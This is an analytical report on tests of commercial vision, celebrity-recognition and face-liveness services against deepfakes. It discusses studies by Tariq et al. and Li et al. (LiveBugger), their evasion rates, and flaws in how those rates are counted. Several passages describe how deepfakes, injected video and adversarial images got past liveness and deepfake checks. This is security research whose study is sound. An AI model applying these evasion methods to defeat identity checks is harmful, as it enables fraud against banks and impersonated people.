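# Cloud AI vision services and synthetic media: the evidence from tests

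## What cloud vision services report, and what counts as being fooled

In a managed cloud vision service, a provider analyzes images or video on its own servers and charges by the request. The customer's software sends a picture over the internet and acts on the result, so the customer doesn't have to train or run a model. Examples include Amazon Rekognition, Google Cloud Vision, and Microsoft's Azure AI Face. Customers use these services to make photo archives searchable, filter what users upload, and check a user's face against a photo on file.

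Some of the pictures that reach these services are synthetic media, meaning images, video or audio that a generative model made or altered. A deepfake is synthetic media that shows a person doing or saying something they did not do or say. Researchers have sent deepfakes to commercial services and counted how many got through. These are black-box tests, in which the tester sees only the inputs and outputs. The counts are easy to misread because "got through" means different things for services that detect fakes and services that identify people by their faces.

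### One request, from image to score

The *Amazon Rekognition FAQs*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), give an example in which a customer sends a photo of people on a tropical beach, as a JPEG or PNG file, to an operation called DetectLabels. A neural network that Amazon has already trained processes the pixels and returns labels, which are names of objects, scenes and concepts, each with a confidence score between 0 and 100. In the example, "Water" gets 99 and "Palm Tree" gets 35. A threshold is the score above which software treats an answer as positive. DetectLabels has a default threshold of 50, so the customer would get the label "Water" but not "Palm Tree". AWS adds that many applications do better with a higher threshold.

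AWS describes the score as the probability that the prediction is correct, but a confidence score need not be a true probability. AWS recommends that customers using its content filter measure accuracy on their own images. BuzzFeed News also reported Amazon's explanation that confidence scores work differently in Rekognition's celebrity tool and its face recognition tool. In the outlet's example, the celebrity tool might match a photo of Johnny Depp in costume as Jack Sparrow to the real Depp at 95% or higher, because Amazon designed it to work that way. Even a single response can contain scores that measure different things. In AWS's sample output for comparing two faces, one 100.0 measures how alike the faces are, and another 100.0 is the confidence that the source picture contains a face.

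Google reports the results of some features as words. Its SafeSearch function, a filter for explicit content, returns a likelihood for each of five categories. The sample answer in Google Cloud's *Detect explicit content (SafeSearch)* gives "unlikely" for adult content, "very unlikely" for spoof and for medical, "likely" for violence and "possible" for racy. Robinson (2016), then a developer advocate at Google, explained in *Filtering inappropriate content with the Cloud Vision API* that the model computes a score from 0 to 1 for each category and the service converts it into a word. According to Google Cloud's *AnnotateImageResponse*, the coarse steps are meant to keep results stable when Google upgrades the model. The customer still has to choose which ratings to act on. Robinson suggested removing only the "very likely" images if the main worry is wrongful removals, and reviewing everything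 rated "possible" or higher if it is missing images that should be removed.

### Which questions each provider covers

Labelling identifies what is in a picture. Face recognition names a person by comparing their face with a database. Face comparison scores how alike the faces in two pictures are, so that software can check a claimed identity. A liveness check tests whether a live person is in front of the camera. It has to withstand presentation attacks, where someone shows the camera a photo, a screen or a mask, and injection attacks, where someone feeds prepared video into the system in place of the camera's signal. A detection service returns a verdict or score on whether media is synthetic. The three large providers differ in which of these services they offer.

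| Question | Amazon Rekognition | Google Cloud Vision | Azure AI Face (sources to 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is in the picture? | Yes | Yes | Faces only |
| Whose face is it? | Yes: celebrities, or faces the customer has stored | No, since September 2025 | Yes, with Microsoft's approval |
| Do two faces match? | Yes | No | Yes, with Microsoft's approval |
| Is a live person present? | Yes | No | Yes, with Microsoft's approval |
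| Is this picture or clip synthetic? | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

In July 2026, AWS's *What is Amazon Rekognition?* listed capabilities ranging from text detection to protective equipment detection, but none that determines whether a generative model made an arbitrary picture. The closest was Face Liveness, which AWS says helps detect printed photos, 3D masks, and deepfake videos that an attacker injects into the video capture system. But Face Liveness tests users as they take a face check, so a newsroom couldn't use it to assess a suspicious clip from social media.

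Google has been moving away from identifying people by their faces. Google Cloud's *Features list* (August 2026 copy) describes face detection that locates faces and rates their expressions, and states that recognising specific individuals is not supported. Cloud Vision once had a celebrity recognition feature, but Google Cloud deprecated it in September 2024 and set its shutdown for 16 September 2025. Web detection, which is still offered, could help with a doctored picture. It lists web pages with full or partial matches of an image, so a person who follows the links may find the original, but would have to compare the two themselves. Google is also moving customers away from its dedicated video service. Google Cloud's *Video Intelligence API Deprecations* gives 14 September 2027 as the shutdown date and recommends the Gemini models instead, which are vision-language models, meaning general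 models that take images and text and answer in text.

Elivanova (2025), in *Privacy in Responsible AI*, compared the three providers using company documents and press reports from 2018 to 2024. She lists six functions in Microsoft's Azure face service: verification (one face against one other), identification (one face against a database), detection, finding similar faces, grouping faces, and liveness. Since 2022, customers have had to submit a use case for approval before using any of them except detection. Microsoft also retired the labels for emotion and gender. None of the six functions judges whether a picture is synthetic, but this list is older than the other two, and Microsoft may have added to it.

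On this evidence, none of the three face and image services gives a general verdict on whether media is synthetic. Amazon and Google do run watermark checks, but these look only for a mark that a generator left in its output.

### What Google means by "spoof"

Google Cloud defines SafeSearch's spoof score as the likelihood that someone modified an image's canonical version "to make it appear funny or offensive". In liveness checks, by contrast, a spoof is an attempt to pass off a photo, mask or recording as a live person, and AWS uses the word that way. When Robinson asked an engineer on the SafeSearch models what the classifier looked for, the engineer said mainly memes, which it identifies by text, typical meme faces and typical backgrounds. She ran a meme through the service and got "very likely", and a heatmap showed that the combination of face and caption had driven the result.

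A convincing face swap in a press photo has no caption and no joke, so it falls outside the definition of spoof. A portrait that a model generated from scratch fits even less well, because it has no canonical version that anyone could have modified. Robinson's description is ten years old and Google may well have retrained the classifier since, but the current definition is still about humour and offence. If a tester submits a deepfake and gets "very unlikely" for spoof, it is therefore a mistake to report that Google judged the picture genuine. It is also a mistake to treat a spoof flag on a deepfake as detection of the fake. If the picture had a slogan printed across it, the slogan is the more likely reason for the flag.

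### A correct name on a false picture

Suppose someone puts a famous actor's face on a stranger's body in a photo of a riot and sends the result to Rekognition's celebrity function. According to AWS's *recognize_celebrities* documentation, the response can include the celebrity's name and ID, web links, the position of the face, some facial attributes, and a match confidence, which AWS defines as the confidence that the recognised face is the celebrity. It has no field for whether a camera took the picture or whether the scene took place. If the swap is good, the actor's name is the correct result, because the customer asked which celebrity's face is in the photo.

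Suppose a news site's software files every picture with a strong match under "photos of the actor" and publishes them. The deepfake has then fooled the news site. Rekognition supplied the name but did not assess whether the picture was authentic; the site's software treated the name as proof that the person was there. In the tests on celebrity deepfakes, the services often returned the celebrity's name, which shows a danger in what customers build on top of the services. But when a liveness check accepts an injected deepfake, or a detection service classifies a fake as genuine, the service itself has failed at the task the provider sells it for.

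A service's failure to name the person in a deepfake also doesn't show that it detected the fake. Rekognition puts any face that matches nobody on its list into a separate group of unrecognised faces. AWS says that blur, fast movement and heavy makeup can all affect recognition in video, and that the function can only identify people whom Amazon trained it on. AWS gives the number of those people as tens of thousands on one page and well over a hundred thousand on another. A study that counts every unnamed deepfake as a successful defence credits the service with detections it did not make.

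For celebrity recognition, this largely excuses the provider. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition improves the accuracy of celebrity recognition, adds new attributes* (2021) restricts the feature to cases where customers expect to find a known celebrity in a produced image or video, and AWS's *Celebrity recognition compared to face search* describes the feature's purpose as searching a large archive for the small set of items likely to contain a given person. The documentation could be clearer, though. AWS warns that an emotion label describes an expression and not a state of mind, since a person with a sad face may be pretending, but it gives no similar warning that a face identified as a celebrity's may be fabricated.

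Face comparison is harder to excuse because AWS itself suggests uses in which a likeness stands in for a person's presence. In its FAQs, it proposes face comparison for verifying a person's identity against a personnel photo, and face search, which looks up one face among many stored ones, for bank payments and entry to buildings. A deepfake that looks enough like an authorized person will correctly get a high similarity score, and the system will approve the payment or entry. Amazon sells its liveness check as a separate function, so a customer who buys only the comparison doesn't get a check that a live person is present.

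### Face swap, face reenactment and face blending

The kind of deepfake matters to these tests because each kind leaves a different identity in the picture. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues, 2026) reviews the common methods. A face swap replaces the face in an existing picture or video with another person's and preserves the pose, lighting and background. A recognition service that works well should name the person whose face was inserted, who was never at the scene. Face reenactment keeps the target's own face but uses a video of somebody else to control its expression and movement. Lip-sync editing mostly changes the mouth to fit a new soundtrack. People in reenacted and lip-synced videos should, if anything, be easier to identify than those in face swaps, because their identity is unchanged and only what they appear to do or say is false.

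Face blending merges a new face into its surroundings by smoothing the boundary, matching the colours and evening out the noise. Gazis and colleagues treat it as part of post-processing, the last stage in making almost any deepfake, rather than as a separate type. Where a test lists blended faces beside swaps and reenactments, the label describes how the image was finished, not whose identity it shows. Blending affects detection by hiding the obvious seams, but according to the review it can leave subtler traces, such as abnormal compression patterns or small inconsistencies between the altered region and the original background.

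### Misses, false alarms and the threshold

When a service does judge authenticity, it can miss a fake by accepting it as genuine, or raise a false alarm by flagging a genuine item as fake. The balance between misses and false alarms depends on the threshold for flagging an item as fake.

A hypothetical detection service scores ten images from 0 to 100, where a higher score means "more likely fake". The five genuine images score 5, 12, 20, 35 and 62. The five fakes score 30, 48, 70, 85 and 96.

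| Threshold | Fakes flagged | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 70, 85, 96 | 2 of 5 (30 and 48) | 1 of 5 (62) |
| 25 | all five | none | 2 of 5 (35 and 62) |

The service and the images are the same in both rows. One tester could report that it misses 40% of fakes and another that it misses none, and both would be right. No threshold removes every error here, because the genuine image at 62 outscores two of the fakes. (If a service scores how genuine an item is, everything turns round, and a miss is a fake that lands above the threshold.)

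AUC, short for area under the curve, describes the ranking without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen fake above a randomly chosen genuine item, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. On a finite set one can compute it by counting pairs:

AUC = (pairs in which the fake scores higher + half the tied pairs) ÷ (all pairs of one fake and one genuine item)

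The ten images make 25 such pairs. The fake at 30 scores higher than three genuine images, the fake at 48 scores higher than four, and the other three fakes score higher than all five, which gives 3 + 4 + 15 = 22 pairs and an AUC of 22 ÷ 25 = 0.88. The AUC is the same for both rows of the table. A vendor could truthfully advertise it even though a customer who leaves the threshold at 50 would miss two in five fakes.

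Testers cannot always compute an AUC for a commercial service, because it requires a score for each item. A yes-or-no answer yields only one pair of error rates, and a scale of five likelihood words produces many ties. Some services also leave testers to choose the cut-off. In *Old Tricks, New Models*, Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026) studied the content filters of Amazon, Google and OpenAI and had to make up a rule for two of the three. They treated an image as unsafe if Amazon's Rekognition returned any moderation label, or if Google's SafeSearch rated a relevant category "likely" or higher. A different rule would have produced different error rates from the same answers. Some studies of detection services condense the errors at one threshold into a single number, the Matthews correlation coefficient. How much a given rate of false alarms matters to a customer depends on how rare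 fakes are among the items the customer checks.

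## Celebrity deepfakes sent to Amazon, Microsoft and Naver

Shahroz Tariq, Sowon Jeon and Simon Woo, of Sungkyunkwan University in Suwon, South Korea, tested how commercial celebrity recognition services respond to deepfakes of famous people. They posted a preprint, *Am I a Real or Fake Celebrity?* (2021), in March 2021 and presented an extended version, *Am I a Real or Fake Celebrity?* (2022), at the Web Conference in April 2022. News outlets reported that Microsoft's service mistook deepfakes for the real celebrity 78% of the time. That figure comes from one of the study's five datasets, and whether it measures a mistake is debatable.

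Woo had attacked such services before. *When George Clooney Is Not George Clooney*, which he published with Keeyoung Kim in 2018, used an algorithm called GenAttack against the celebrity recognition services of Amazon and Naver, a South Korean internet company. GenAttack makes small changes to a picture until the classifier returns a wrong answer, so a person still recognizes Clooney but the service doesn't. The pictures in the deepfake study instead look like the celebrity to both people and software, but the event they show is fake.

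### What the researchers sent

The test covered Amazon Rekognition, Microsoft's Azure Cognitive Services and Naver's celebrity recognition. Google also had a celebrity feature at the time, but according to VentureBeat it turned down the researchers' formal request for access, so the study has no figure for Google.

The team used five datasets of film stars, singers, athletes and politicians. Three were public and the team built the other two. Together they held 8,119 deepfake videos, made up of face swaps, face reenactments and blended faces. The researchers cropped faces from video frames and sent them to the services, which returned either a name and a score or no name.

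Cropping makes the three services easier to compare, because every request contains one face and nothing else. It also differs from ordinary use, where a customer such as a newspaper archive would send the whole frame and the service would have to find the face.

Tariq and colleagues report 16,239 fake images, but the rows of their dataset table sum to 16,194, a difference too small to affect any conclusion. It matters more that the dataset has about two images per video. Two frames of the same person in the same clip are likely to get the same answer, so the sample is effectively smaller than 16,000.

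### Two ways to count a success

The study calls each submission a "deepfake impersonation attack" and counts success in two ways. A targeted attack succeeds if the service names the celebrity the deepfake impersonates, while a non-targeted attack succeeds if it names any celebrity. The non-targeted rate therefore includes every targeted success, and the difference between the two rates is the share of deepfakes that were given the wrong celebrity's name.

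The two rates can reward odd behaviour. Consider three imaginary services:

| Imaginary service | Targeted rate | Non-targeted rate |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises every celebrity perfectly | 100% | 100% |
| Always returns the nearest face on a list that lacks the tested celebrities | 0% | 100% |
| Never returns a name | 0% | 0% |

By the targeted rate, the perfect recogniser looks the most vulnerable of the three, and the service that never identifies anyone ties for the most secure.

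The study also compares the services on fidelity, confidence and similarity, which rank them differently from the success rates. The researchers could compare a fake's confidence score with the score for a real photo of the same person. Microsoft's service named the target more often than Amazon's did, but the researchers described Amazon's as considerably more susceptible because its confidence scores tended to be so high.

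### 78% on one dataset, 33% on all five

The highest targeted rates come from VoxCelebTH, a dataset of face reenactments. On it, Microsoft's service returned the intended celebrity for 78.0% of the fakes and Amazon's for 68.7%. Both rates are about 2.4 times the companies' targeted rates over all five datasets, which were 33.1% for Microsoft and 28.0% for Amazon. Naver's overall rate was 4.7%.

News outlets reported the two high figures, 78% and 68.7%, differently. Biometric Update's *Researchers show deepfakes can beat face biometric web services, propose defense strategy* attributed them to VoxCelebTH and also gave the overall rates. VentureBeat wrote "up to 78%" near the top but later gave 78% and 68.7% as plain rates, without naming a dataset. ID Tech Wire wrongly presented them as rates over all 8,119 deepfakes. VentureBeat also described the study as a test of Microsoft and Amazon,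 leaving out Naver, whose targeted rate was by far the lowest. Neither Microsoft nor Amazon would comment to VentureBeat.

The overall figures need some care too. One can recompute them from the study's own results by weighting each dataset's rate by its number of images:

| Service | Overall targeted rate as published | Mean weighted by number of images |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33.1% | 32.7% |
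| Amazon | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| Naver | 4.7% | 2.8% |

The published figures for Microsoft and Amazon are close to the weighted means, but Naver's instead nearly equals the plain average of its five rates, 4.6%. The 45 missing images can't explain the differences. Even if the attack had succeeded with all of them, Amazon's weighted mean would rise only to 27.5% and Naver's to 3.1%. Either the authors averaged in more than one way or the table contains an error. The choice of average hardly changes the result for Microsoft and Amazon, but it changes Naver's rate by about two thirds.

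A weighted mean depends on the mix of datasets, which the researchers chose. Suppose a service names the target in 70% of reenactments and 10% of everything else. Its overall rate is 22% if reenactments make up a fifth of the test images, 34% if they make up two fifths, and 58% if they make up four fifths. So 33.1% isn't an estimate of how often Microsoft's service would name the target in deepfakes found on the internet, where nobody had fixed the proportions. The figures for individual datasets are less affected by this problem because each describes a fairly uniform set of fakes.

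VentureBeat reports that in one of the public datasets the researchers impersonated 94 of 100 celebrities to Microsoft's service. For someone who wants to pass as a particular celebrity, this count of people is more relevant than a count of images, because they can submit several fakes and need only one to work. The failures probably cluster by celebrity, since a service will fail to recognize every picture of someone who isn't on its list.

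### Why Naver has the lowest rate and the highest

Naver had the lowest targeted rate of the three services but the highest non-targeted rate, which helps explain why the researchers found "no clear winner among the three APIs".

Naver's results follow the pattern of the second imaginary service in the table above. Its tool returned a celebrity's name for nearly every face it received, and the name was usually wrong. The most likely explanation has two parts. First, the tool seems to return the closest face on its list even when the match is poor, whereas Amazon's can leave a face unnamed. Second, a Korean company's list may well be missing many of the people in these datasets, which lean towards Hollywood. The tool can't correctly name even a good deepfake of a celebrity who isn't on its list.

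On that reading, Naver's low targeted rate isn't evidence that the service resists deepfakes, because it would probably miss the same people in genuine photos. It might also give a celebrity's name to a genuine photo of a stranger, so the high non-targeted rate isn't evidence that deepfakes fooled it. The preprint's abstract gives 99.9% as the maximum non-targeted rate, but that figure is hard to interpret without the corresponding rate for genuine photos of people who are not famous.

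VentureBeat reports, without naming the dataset, that Rekognition mistook deepfakes of one celebrity for another real celebrity 40% of the time. If this is really the study's non-targeted rate, it includes correct names and overstates the problem. If VentureBeat described it correctly, it is more damaging to Amazon than the 68.7%, because the service got the wrong person when identifying celebrities is what Amazon sells it to do. Wrong names are harder to judge when a face swap combines two celebrities, one who supplied the face and one who supplied the head and body, because a poor swap leaves traces of both.

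### Fakes that scored above the real photo

The researchers also found that Amazon gave 902 of 3,200 deepfakes, or 28%, a higher confidence score than it gave a real image of the same celebrity.

Amazon's score rates only how well a face matches the celebrity, so the higher scores for those fakes do not mean that Amazon rated them as more genuine. A sharp, well-lit, front-facing fake can easily match better than a real photo taken from the side.

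The finding shows that customers can't reliably block deepfakes by raising the threshold, because fakes don't always score lower than real photos. For those 902 pairs, any threshold low enough to accept the real photo accepts the fake too. For the other 2,298 pairs, there may be a threshold that separates the two, but a customer has to set one threshold for everybody. If the confidence score is used as a makeshift detector and pairs are counted as in the AUC, but with each fake matched to a photo of the same person, the real photo scores higher at most 72% of the time. That is better than guessing, but far too weak for deciding which pictures to publish.

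### Did the services make a mistake?

The First Order Motion Model, one of the reenactment tools that Tariq and colleagues cite, animates a single still photo of a person using a video of someone else. If the photo shows a famous singer, the output shows the singer's face with the other person's expressions. A service that returns the singer's name is then correct, as with the actor in the riot photo.

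The researchers attribute the high success rates to deepfakes' tendency to preserve the identity of the person they depict. But if the identity is preserved, then 78.0% on VoxCelebTH looks like a recognition rate on slightly degraded pictures of celebrities. It should be compared with the share of genuine frames of the same people that Microsoft's service names. If that share were 80%, reenactment would have barely reduced recognition, and the "attack" would amount to the service recognizing celebrities as it normally does.

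At the time, Microsoft treated checking authenticity as a separate task from recognizing celebrities. In September 2020 it had announced Video Authenticator, a tool that gives a confidence score for whether a photo or video has been artificially manipulated.

Tariq and colleagues answer this by pointing to what customers do with the name. They acknowledge in their 2022 abstract that most of the services make no specific claim to withstand deepfakes, but add that "authentication mechanisms may get built" on top of them anyway. They cite a 2019 post by Enrico Bergamo on Amazon's developer blog, whose title refers to using Rekognition and Amazon Cognito, AWS's login service, to "authenticate applications through facial recognition". Given this post and the uses that AWS proposes in its own FAQs, it is hard for Amazon to say that customers invented the practice. Some vendors have also claimed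 to protect against fakes. Face++, a Chinese face recognition company, advertised its face comparison in 2021 with the words "Protection against Fake Face Attacks", so accepting a deepfake would contradict its own claim.

They also worry about social media. If a platform relies on face recognition to tag people, it will tag them in fabricated scenes too, and the tags will help the false story spread. The harm is real, but the remedy isn't obvious, because victims can use the same ability. An actor who wants to find every deepfake of herself needs a service that recognises her face in them.

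The authentication argument is the stronger of the two, but the celebrity test supports it only indirectly, because banks don't use celebrity recognisers to log customers in. The researchers maintain that the attack generalises easily to people who are not famous, and there is a decent argument for this. To name a celebrity, a service has to find that the face resembles the right person more than it resembles anyone else on a long list, and that the resemblance is strong enough, whereas to confirm a claimed identity it only has to find that the resemblance is strong enough. So with the same model and the same threshold, a fake that gets the right name from a long list should also pass a one-to-one comparison.

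The assumption of "the same model and the same threshold" may not hold for a bank's login system. A celebrity recogniser may have learned a star's face from many pictures, while a bank may hold a single passport photo. A bank can also require a much higher similarity score than a photo archive would. Its login system may include a liveness check, which the researchers' cropped images did not have to pass. However, *Seeing is Living?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) found that most commercial liveness services were also vulnerable to deepfakes.

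### A detector in front of the service

The researchers propose running a deepfake detector on each incoming image, blocking any that seem fake and passing the rest on to Amazon, Microsoft or Naver. They used existing detectors and planned to build a web service that would screen requests this way. The preprint's abstract reports that screening cuts success rates to as low as 0% for targeted attacks and 0.02% for non-targeted ones. Biometric Update reported that overall targeted rates fell below 4% for Amazon, 5% for Microsoft and 1% for Naver.

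These combined figures are products. The study takes the service's old success rate and multiplies it by the detector's error rate:

remaining success rate = old success rate × detector's error rate

For Amazon and a detector that errs 1.8% of the time, this gives 28.0% × 1.8% = 0.50%.

The multiplication assumes that fakes the detector misses are as likely as other fakes to get the celebrity's name. Out of 1,000 deepfakes, Amazon's service names the target in 280 and the detector misses 18. If being named and being missed are unrelated, about 5 of the 18 will also get the right name, which gives the 0.50%. But if all 18 are among the 280, the remaining rate is 1.8%, and if none are, it is zero. A link in either direction is plausible. A very well-made fake probably leaves few traces for the detector and keeps a good likeness, while heavy compression may hide the traces and blur the face.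 Running the recogniser on the fakes that the detector missed would show the actual rate.

A second difficulty is that "error" covers both misses and false alarms, and only a miss helps an attacker. The study says that the errors of one detector, DD2, are mostly false alarms, yet its calculation treats all of them as misses. If that explanation is right, the combined rate for DD2 overstates how often attacks succeed and doesn't show the actual problem, which is that the filter blocks genuine pictures. The confusion may be one of wording. The study also says that false positives can increase an attack's success, which makes sense only if "positive" means "judged genuine", and in that case DD2's errors would be misses after all.

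The largest doubt is that the authors trained and tested the detectors on the same datasets, so each detector had already learned from fakes made by the same methods, which is the easiest condition for a detector. They warn that existing detectors may not work well on new kinds of deepfake. In *Why Do Facial Deepfake Detectors Fail?* (2023), a detector with 98.0% accuracy on the collection it was trained for fell to 52.6% on another. Using that 47.4% error rate in the formula instead of 1.8% would raise Amazon's targeted rate from 0.5% to about 13%. This figure is rough because accuracy also counts false alarms, but it shows that the result depends almost entirely on the detector.

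### The 2022 version and the services since

*Am I a Real or Fake Celebrity?* (Tariq, Jeon and Woo, 2022), the version presented at the Web Conference, extended the test from celebrity recognition to face verification services and open-source face recognition tools. Adding verification was the right response to the objection that nobody uses celebrity recognition to log in. The abstract still leads with the 78.0% targeted rate, the same as the preprint's maximum, but no longer mentions a non-targeted rate.

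The paper also introduces a new defence, adversarial training, which generally means training a model on inputs designed to fool it. This reduced the success rate of targeted attacks to 1.26% at best. Outsiders can't retrain Amazon's or Microsoft's models, so a customer could apply the defence to its own model, such as a detector placed in front of the service, but not to the service itself.

Fewer services would be available to someone repeating the celebrity test today. Google's celebrity feature, which the researchers could not access in 2021, has now passed its shutdown date. Microsoft has required approval since 2022, at least for identifying or verifying faces, which limits who can use face recognition but does not make it better at spotting fakes. Amazon still offers celebrity recognition, and in 2021 it announced an improvement in the feature's accuracy.

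Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the study on the services' current versions. Most of the papers that ACM's digital library listed as citing it in March 2025 are about building or testing deepfake detectors. Ng and Plataniotis returned to face verification in a 2024 workshop paper, but they examined open models (VGG-Face, DeepFace and Facenet), which researchers can download and run without a cloud provider's consent.

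The services have changed since the 2021 rates were measured, so those rates can't be quoted as current. The targeted rate seems more likely to have risen than fallen, because Amazon has worked to make its celebrity recognition more accurate, and a more accurate recogniser should name more of the people in reenacted videos. A higher rate in a new test therefore wouldn't by itself show that Amazon had become careless about deepfakes. To tell recognition from error, the test would also have to send genuine frames of the same celebrities and count right and wrong names separately.

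## Deepfakes sent to face liveness checks

The celebrity recognition services only had to identify a face. A bank that lets people open an account from home also needs to know whether the applicant is really in front of the camera, and it can use a cloud provider's liveness check for this.

### The steps of a remote identity check

The customer's app photographs or films the user's face and sends the recording to the provider. According to Li and colleagues, the provider's software then runs up to three checks. The liveness check looks for presentation attacks and, if the app asked the user to speak or move, confirms that they did. Some services then run a deepfake check, which looks for traces of a generative model. The last check compares the face with a reference picture. The user gets in only if the recording passes every check.

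Li and colleagues sort the liveness checks on the market into four kinds:

| Kind of check | What the user does | What the service tests |
|---|---|---|
| Still image | Uploads one photo of their face | Signs of a printed photo, a screen or a mask |
| Silent video | Films their face for a moment | The same signs, over a clip |
| Spoken digits | Films themselves reading out digits that the service picks | Also whether the sound contains those digits and, in some services, whether the lips move |
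| Requested actions | Blinks, turns their head or opens their mouth when told to | Also whether the video shows those actions |

Asking for random digits or actions should stop an attacker from sending an old recording of the victim, because the attacker cannot know in advance what the service will ask for. It offers less protection against software that puts the victim's face on a person following the instructions.

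An attacker can also bypass the camera. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Principles of Designing Robust Remote Face Anti-Spoofing Systems*, point out that a phone's or computer's operating system cannot confirm that a video stream comes from a real camera. An attacker who controls the device can therefore send the provider any video. The researchers rate both presentation attacks and injected deepfakes as highly likely, and the injection of a genuine recording of the victim as moderately likely.

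Xu and colleagues work at Amazon, which sells its own liveness check. In their experiments, the simplest kind of model, which judges a single picture without asking the user to do anything, struggled with injected fakes. They would use such models only for low-value transactions on devices whose cameras the operator can trust. They tested published research models, so their results don't measure the error rate of Amazon's product.

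### Finding out which defences are switched on

The largest test of commercial liveness checks against deepfakes is still the one that Li and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2022. They built a framework called LiveBugger and used it to test six large Chinese vendors, code-named BD, TC, HW, CW, ST and iFT. They assumed an attacker with one photo of the victim and no inside knowledge of the service. LiveBugger turned the photo into fakes with six programs, two for face swaps and four for face reenactment. The photos came from a research collection of social media pictures, and the videos came from a collection of people filmed for anti-spoofing research. The team used the vendors' recommended thresholds.

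Before sending any fakes, the researchers tested which checks each service ran, because vendors don't always document their defences and a documented defence may not work. They sent pairs of genuine videos that differed in one respect and compared how often each version passed. For example, to find out whether a service checked that a video was continuous, they sent normal clips and the same clips with the frames out of order. If the scrambled clips passed about as often as the normal ones, the service wasn't checking continuity.

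None of the six services checked continuity. BD advertised a test of whether the speaker's lips match the digits, yet it accepted videos in which the lips didn't move. TC required some lip movement, but only CW compared that movement with the digits. The method needs only ordinary access to the service, so a customer could use it to check a vendor's claims before signing a contract.

The team then measured four rates for the fakes. The liveness evasion rate is the share that passes the liveness stage, including any digits or actions. The anti-deepfake evasion rate is the share that passes the deepfake check, where there is one. The face matching rate is the share that the service accepts as the victim, and the overall evasion rate is the share that passes every stage. In one run on BD's silent-video check, the rates for reenactments were 100% for liveness, 49% for the deepfake check, 100%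 for face matching and 49% overall, so only the deepfake check stopped any of them. Li and colleagues counted the fakes that passed every stage, so their overall rate does not assume that the stages fail independently, unlike the combined rate that Tariq and colleagues estimated by multiplication.

### Evasion rates by vendor and type of check

The table compares the share of fakes that passed with the share of genuine recordings that passed. For each service, the rate for fakes is from the most successful program.

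| Check and vendor | Genuine recordings accepted | Fakes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Still image, BD | 68% | 78% |
| Still image, TC | 42% | 56% |
| Still image, CW | 97% | over 95% |
| Still image, iFT | 99% | over 95% |
| Silent video, BD | 25% | over 40% |
| Silent video, TC | 72% | over 40% |
| Silent video, ST | 62% | over 40% |
| Silent video, CW | 97% | over 90% |
| Silent video, iFT | 62% | over 40% |

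On the still-image checks of BD and TC, fakes passed more often than genuine photos. The comparison is biased toward the fakes, because Li and colleagues built them on pictures that the service had already accepted, whereas the genuine photos were a random sample of 200, some with poor lighting or an awkward pose. Even so, the face swaps got past the two vendors' deepfake checks 94% and 99% of the time. The researchers recommend giving up still-image checks altogether.

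The silent-video rates don't have this problem, because the team chose the source videos at random. But it chose only five, and the choice of source video greatly affects how often face swaps pass. In a later experiment on CW, swaps built on videos that had passed the check passed 96% of the time, compared with 51% for swaps built on videos that had failed.

The low figures for genuine videos are also odd. BD's check rejected three out of four of them, and no bank could keep a check that rejected that many real customers. The research clips probably look different from the phone footage that BD's engineers expected, so the rates for fakes may also differ in everyday use.

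The team also sent BD and TC replayed photos and videos, the kind of attack these services were built to stop, and at most 4.9% passed. A vendor could therefore honestly report excellent results against replays and still accept four in ten injected deepfakes.

Asking users to speak digits did little to stop deepfakes. BD's spoken-digit check accepted more than 60% of the best fakes, a higher rate than its silent-video check, even though it verified that the synthetic voice spoke the right digits. Li and colleagues suspect that BD judges the sound and the face separately, so that it accepts any soundtrack with the right digits. CW compares lip movements with the digits, which cut the overall acceptance rate to zero until the researchers prepared videos with matching lips. About 60% of the best fakes then passed. Asking for more digits made no difference on any of the three services where the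 researchers tried it.

Checks that required users to perform actions did no better. HW accepted about 80% of the best fakes, whether it required one action or four, and whether it required a blink or a turn of the head. The software accepted fakes with large head movements, which the team had expected to be harder to fake, even though the videos looked visibly wrong to people. The results cover only HW and TC because BD's action check had a video encoding fault that its customer service had confirmed but not fixed.

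According to the abstract, a refined, two-stage attack raised the success rate "by up to 70%". That is a gain of 70 percentage points, from 22% to 92% on BD. On TC, the same refinement raised the rate from 5% to 20%, a gain of 15 points.

### A deepfake check that missed the poorer fakes

Only BD and TC had a deepfake check. On the other four services, a fake that passed for a live person only had to get through the face comparison, which rarely stopped one. The deepfake check helped in some cases. For example, BD's liveness stage accepted nearly all the videos made with ICface, a reenactment program, but its deepfake check then rejected every one.

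But the researchers also found that BD's check rejected some convincing fakes and accepted some crude ones. They show frames from a blurry video that passed and a clean one that failed. The shares of silent videos that passed the two deepfake checks, collected from several of the paper's experiments, suggest that the picture is more complicated than good against poor:

| Video sent | Passed BD's deepfake check | Passed TC's deepfake check |
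|---|---|---|
| Genuine, first sample | 37% | 100% |
| Genuine, second sample | 58–72%, depending on the group filmed | 92–99% |
| Face swap (FaceShifter) | 57–65% | 100% |
| Reenactment (First Order Motion Model) | 22–49% | 52–59% |

Both checks let the face swaps through much more often than the reenactments. Li and colleagues take the reenactments' higher face matching rate as a sign of higher quality. But that rate measures resemblance to the victim, and a reenactment starts from the victim's own photo, so a good match is weak evidence that the video looks clean. BD caught all the output of ICface, an older reenactment program. The type of fake may therefore explain the difference in pass rates better than its quality does.

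The authors' further explanation is that FaceShifter learned to make its fakes by competing against a model that tried to tell them from real pictures, which is close to what a deepfake check does. They retrained the First Order Motion Model in the same way, and its pass rate on BD's check rose from 33% to 46%, although they could see no difference in the videos. This is the better evidence because only the training changed between the two runs. It also means that a human reviewer's impression of a fake is a poor guide to whether the software will catch it.

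TC's check passed almost every genuine video and stopped over 40% of the reenactments, so it did some good. BD's check was no better than guessing against face swaps. It passed about 60% of them and either a similar or a much lower share of genuine videos, depending on the sample. Both samples of genuine videos came from the same collection, so something other than authenticity, perhaps the lighting or the room, must have strongly affected BD's verdicts.

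### Uneven results by gender and race

To look for bias, the team sent 100 genuine videos from each of several groups to BD and TC. TC's liveness stage accepted 78% of the women's videos and 46% of the men's, while BD's accepted 96% of the women's and 74% of the men's. TC accepted 67% of the videos of white people and 43% of those of people of colour. BD accepted 89% and 82%, a difference that was barely statistically significant. BD's deepfake check, by contrast, passed 72% of the videos of people of colour and 58% of those of white people.

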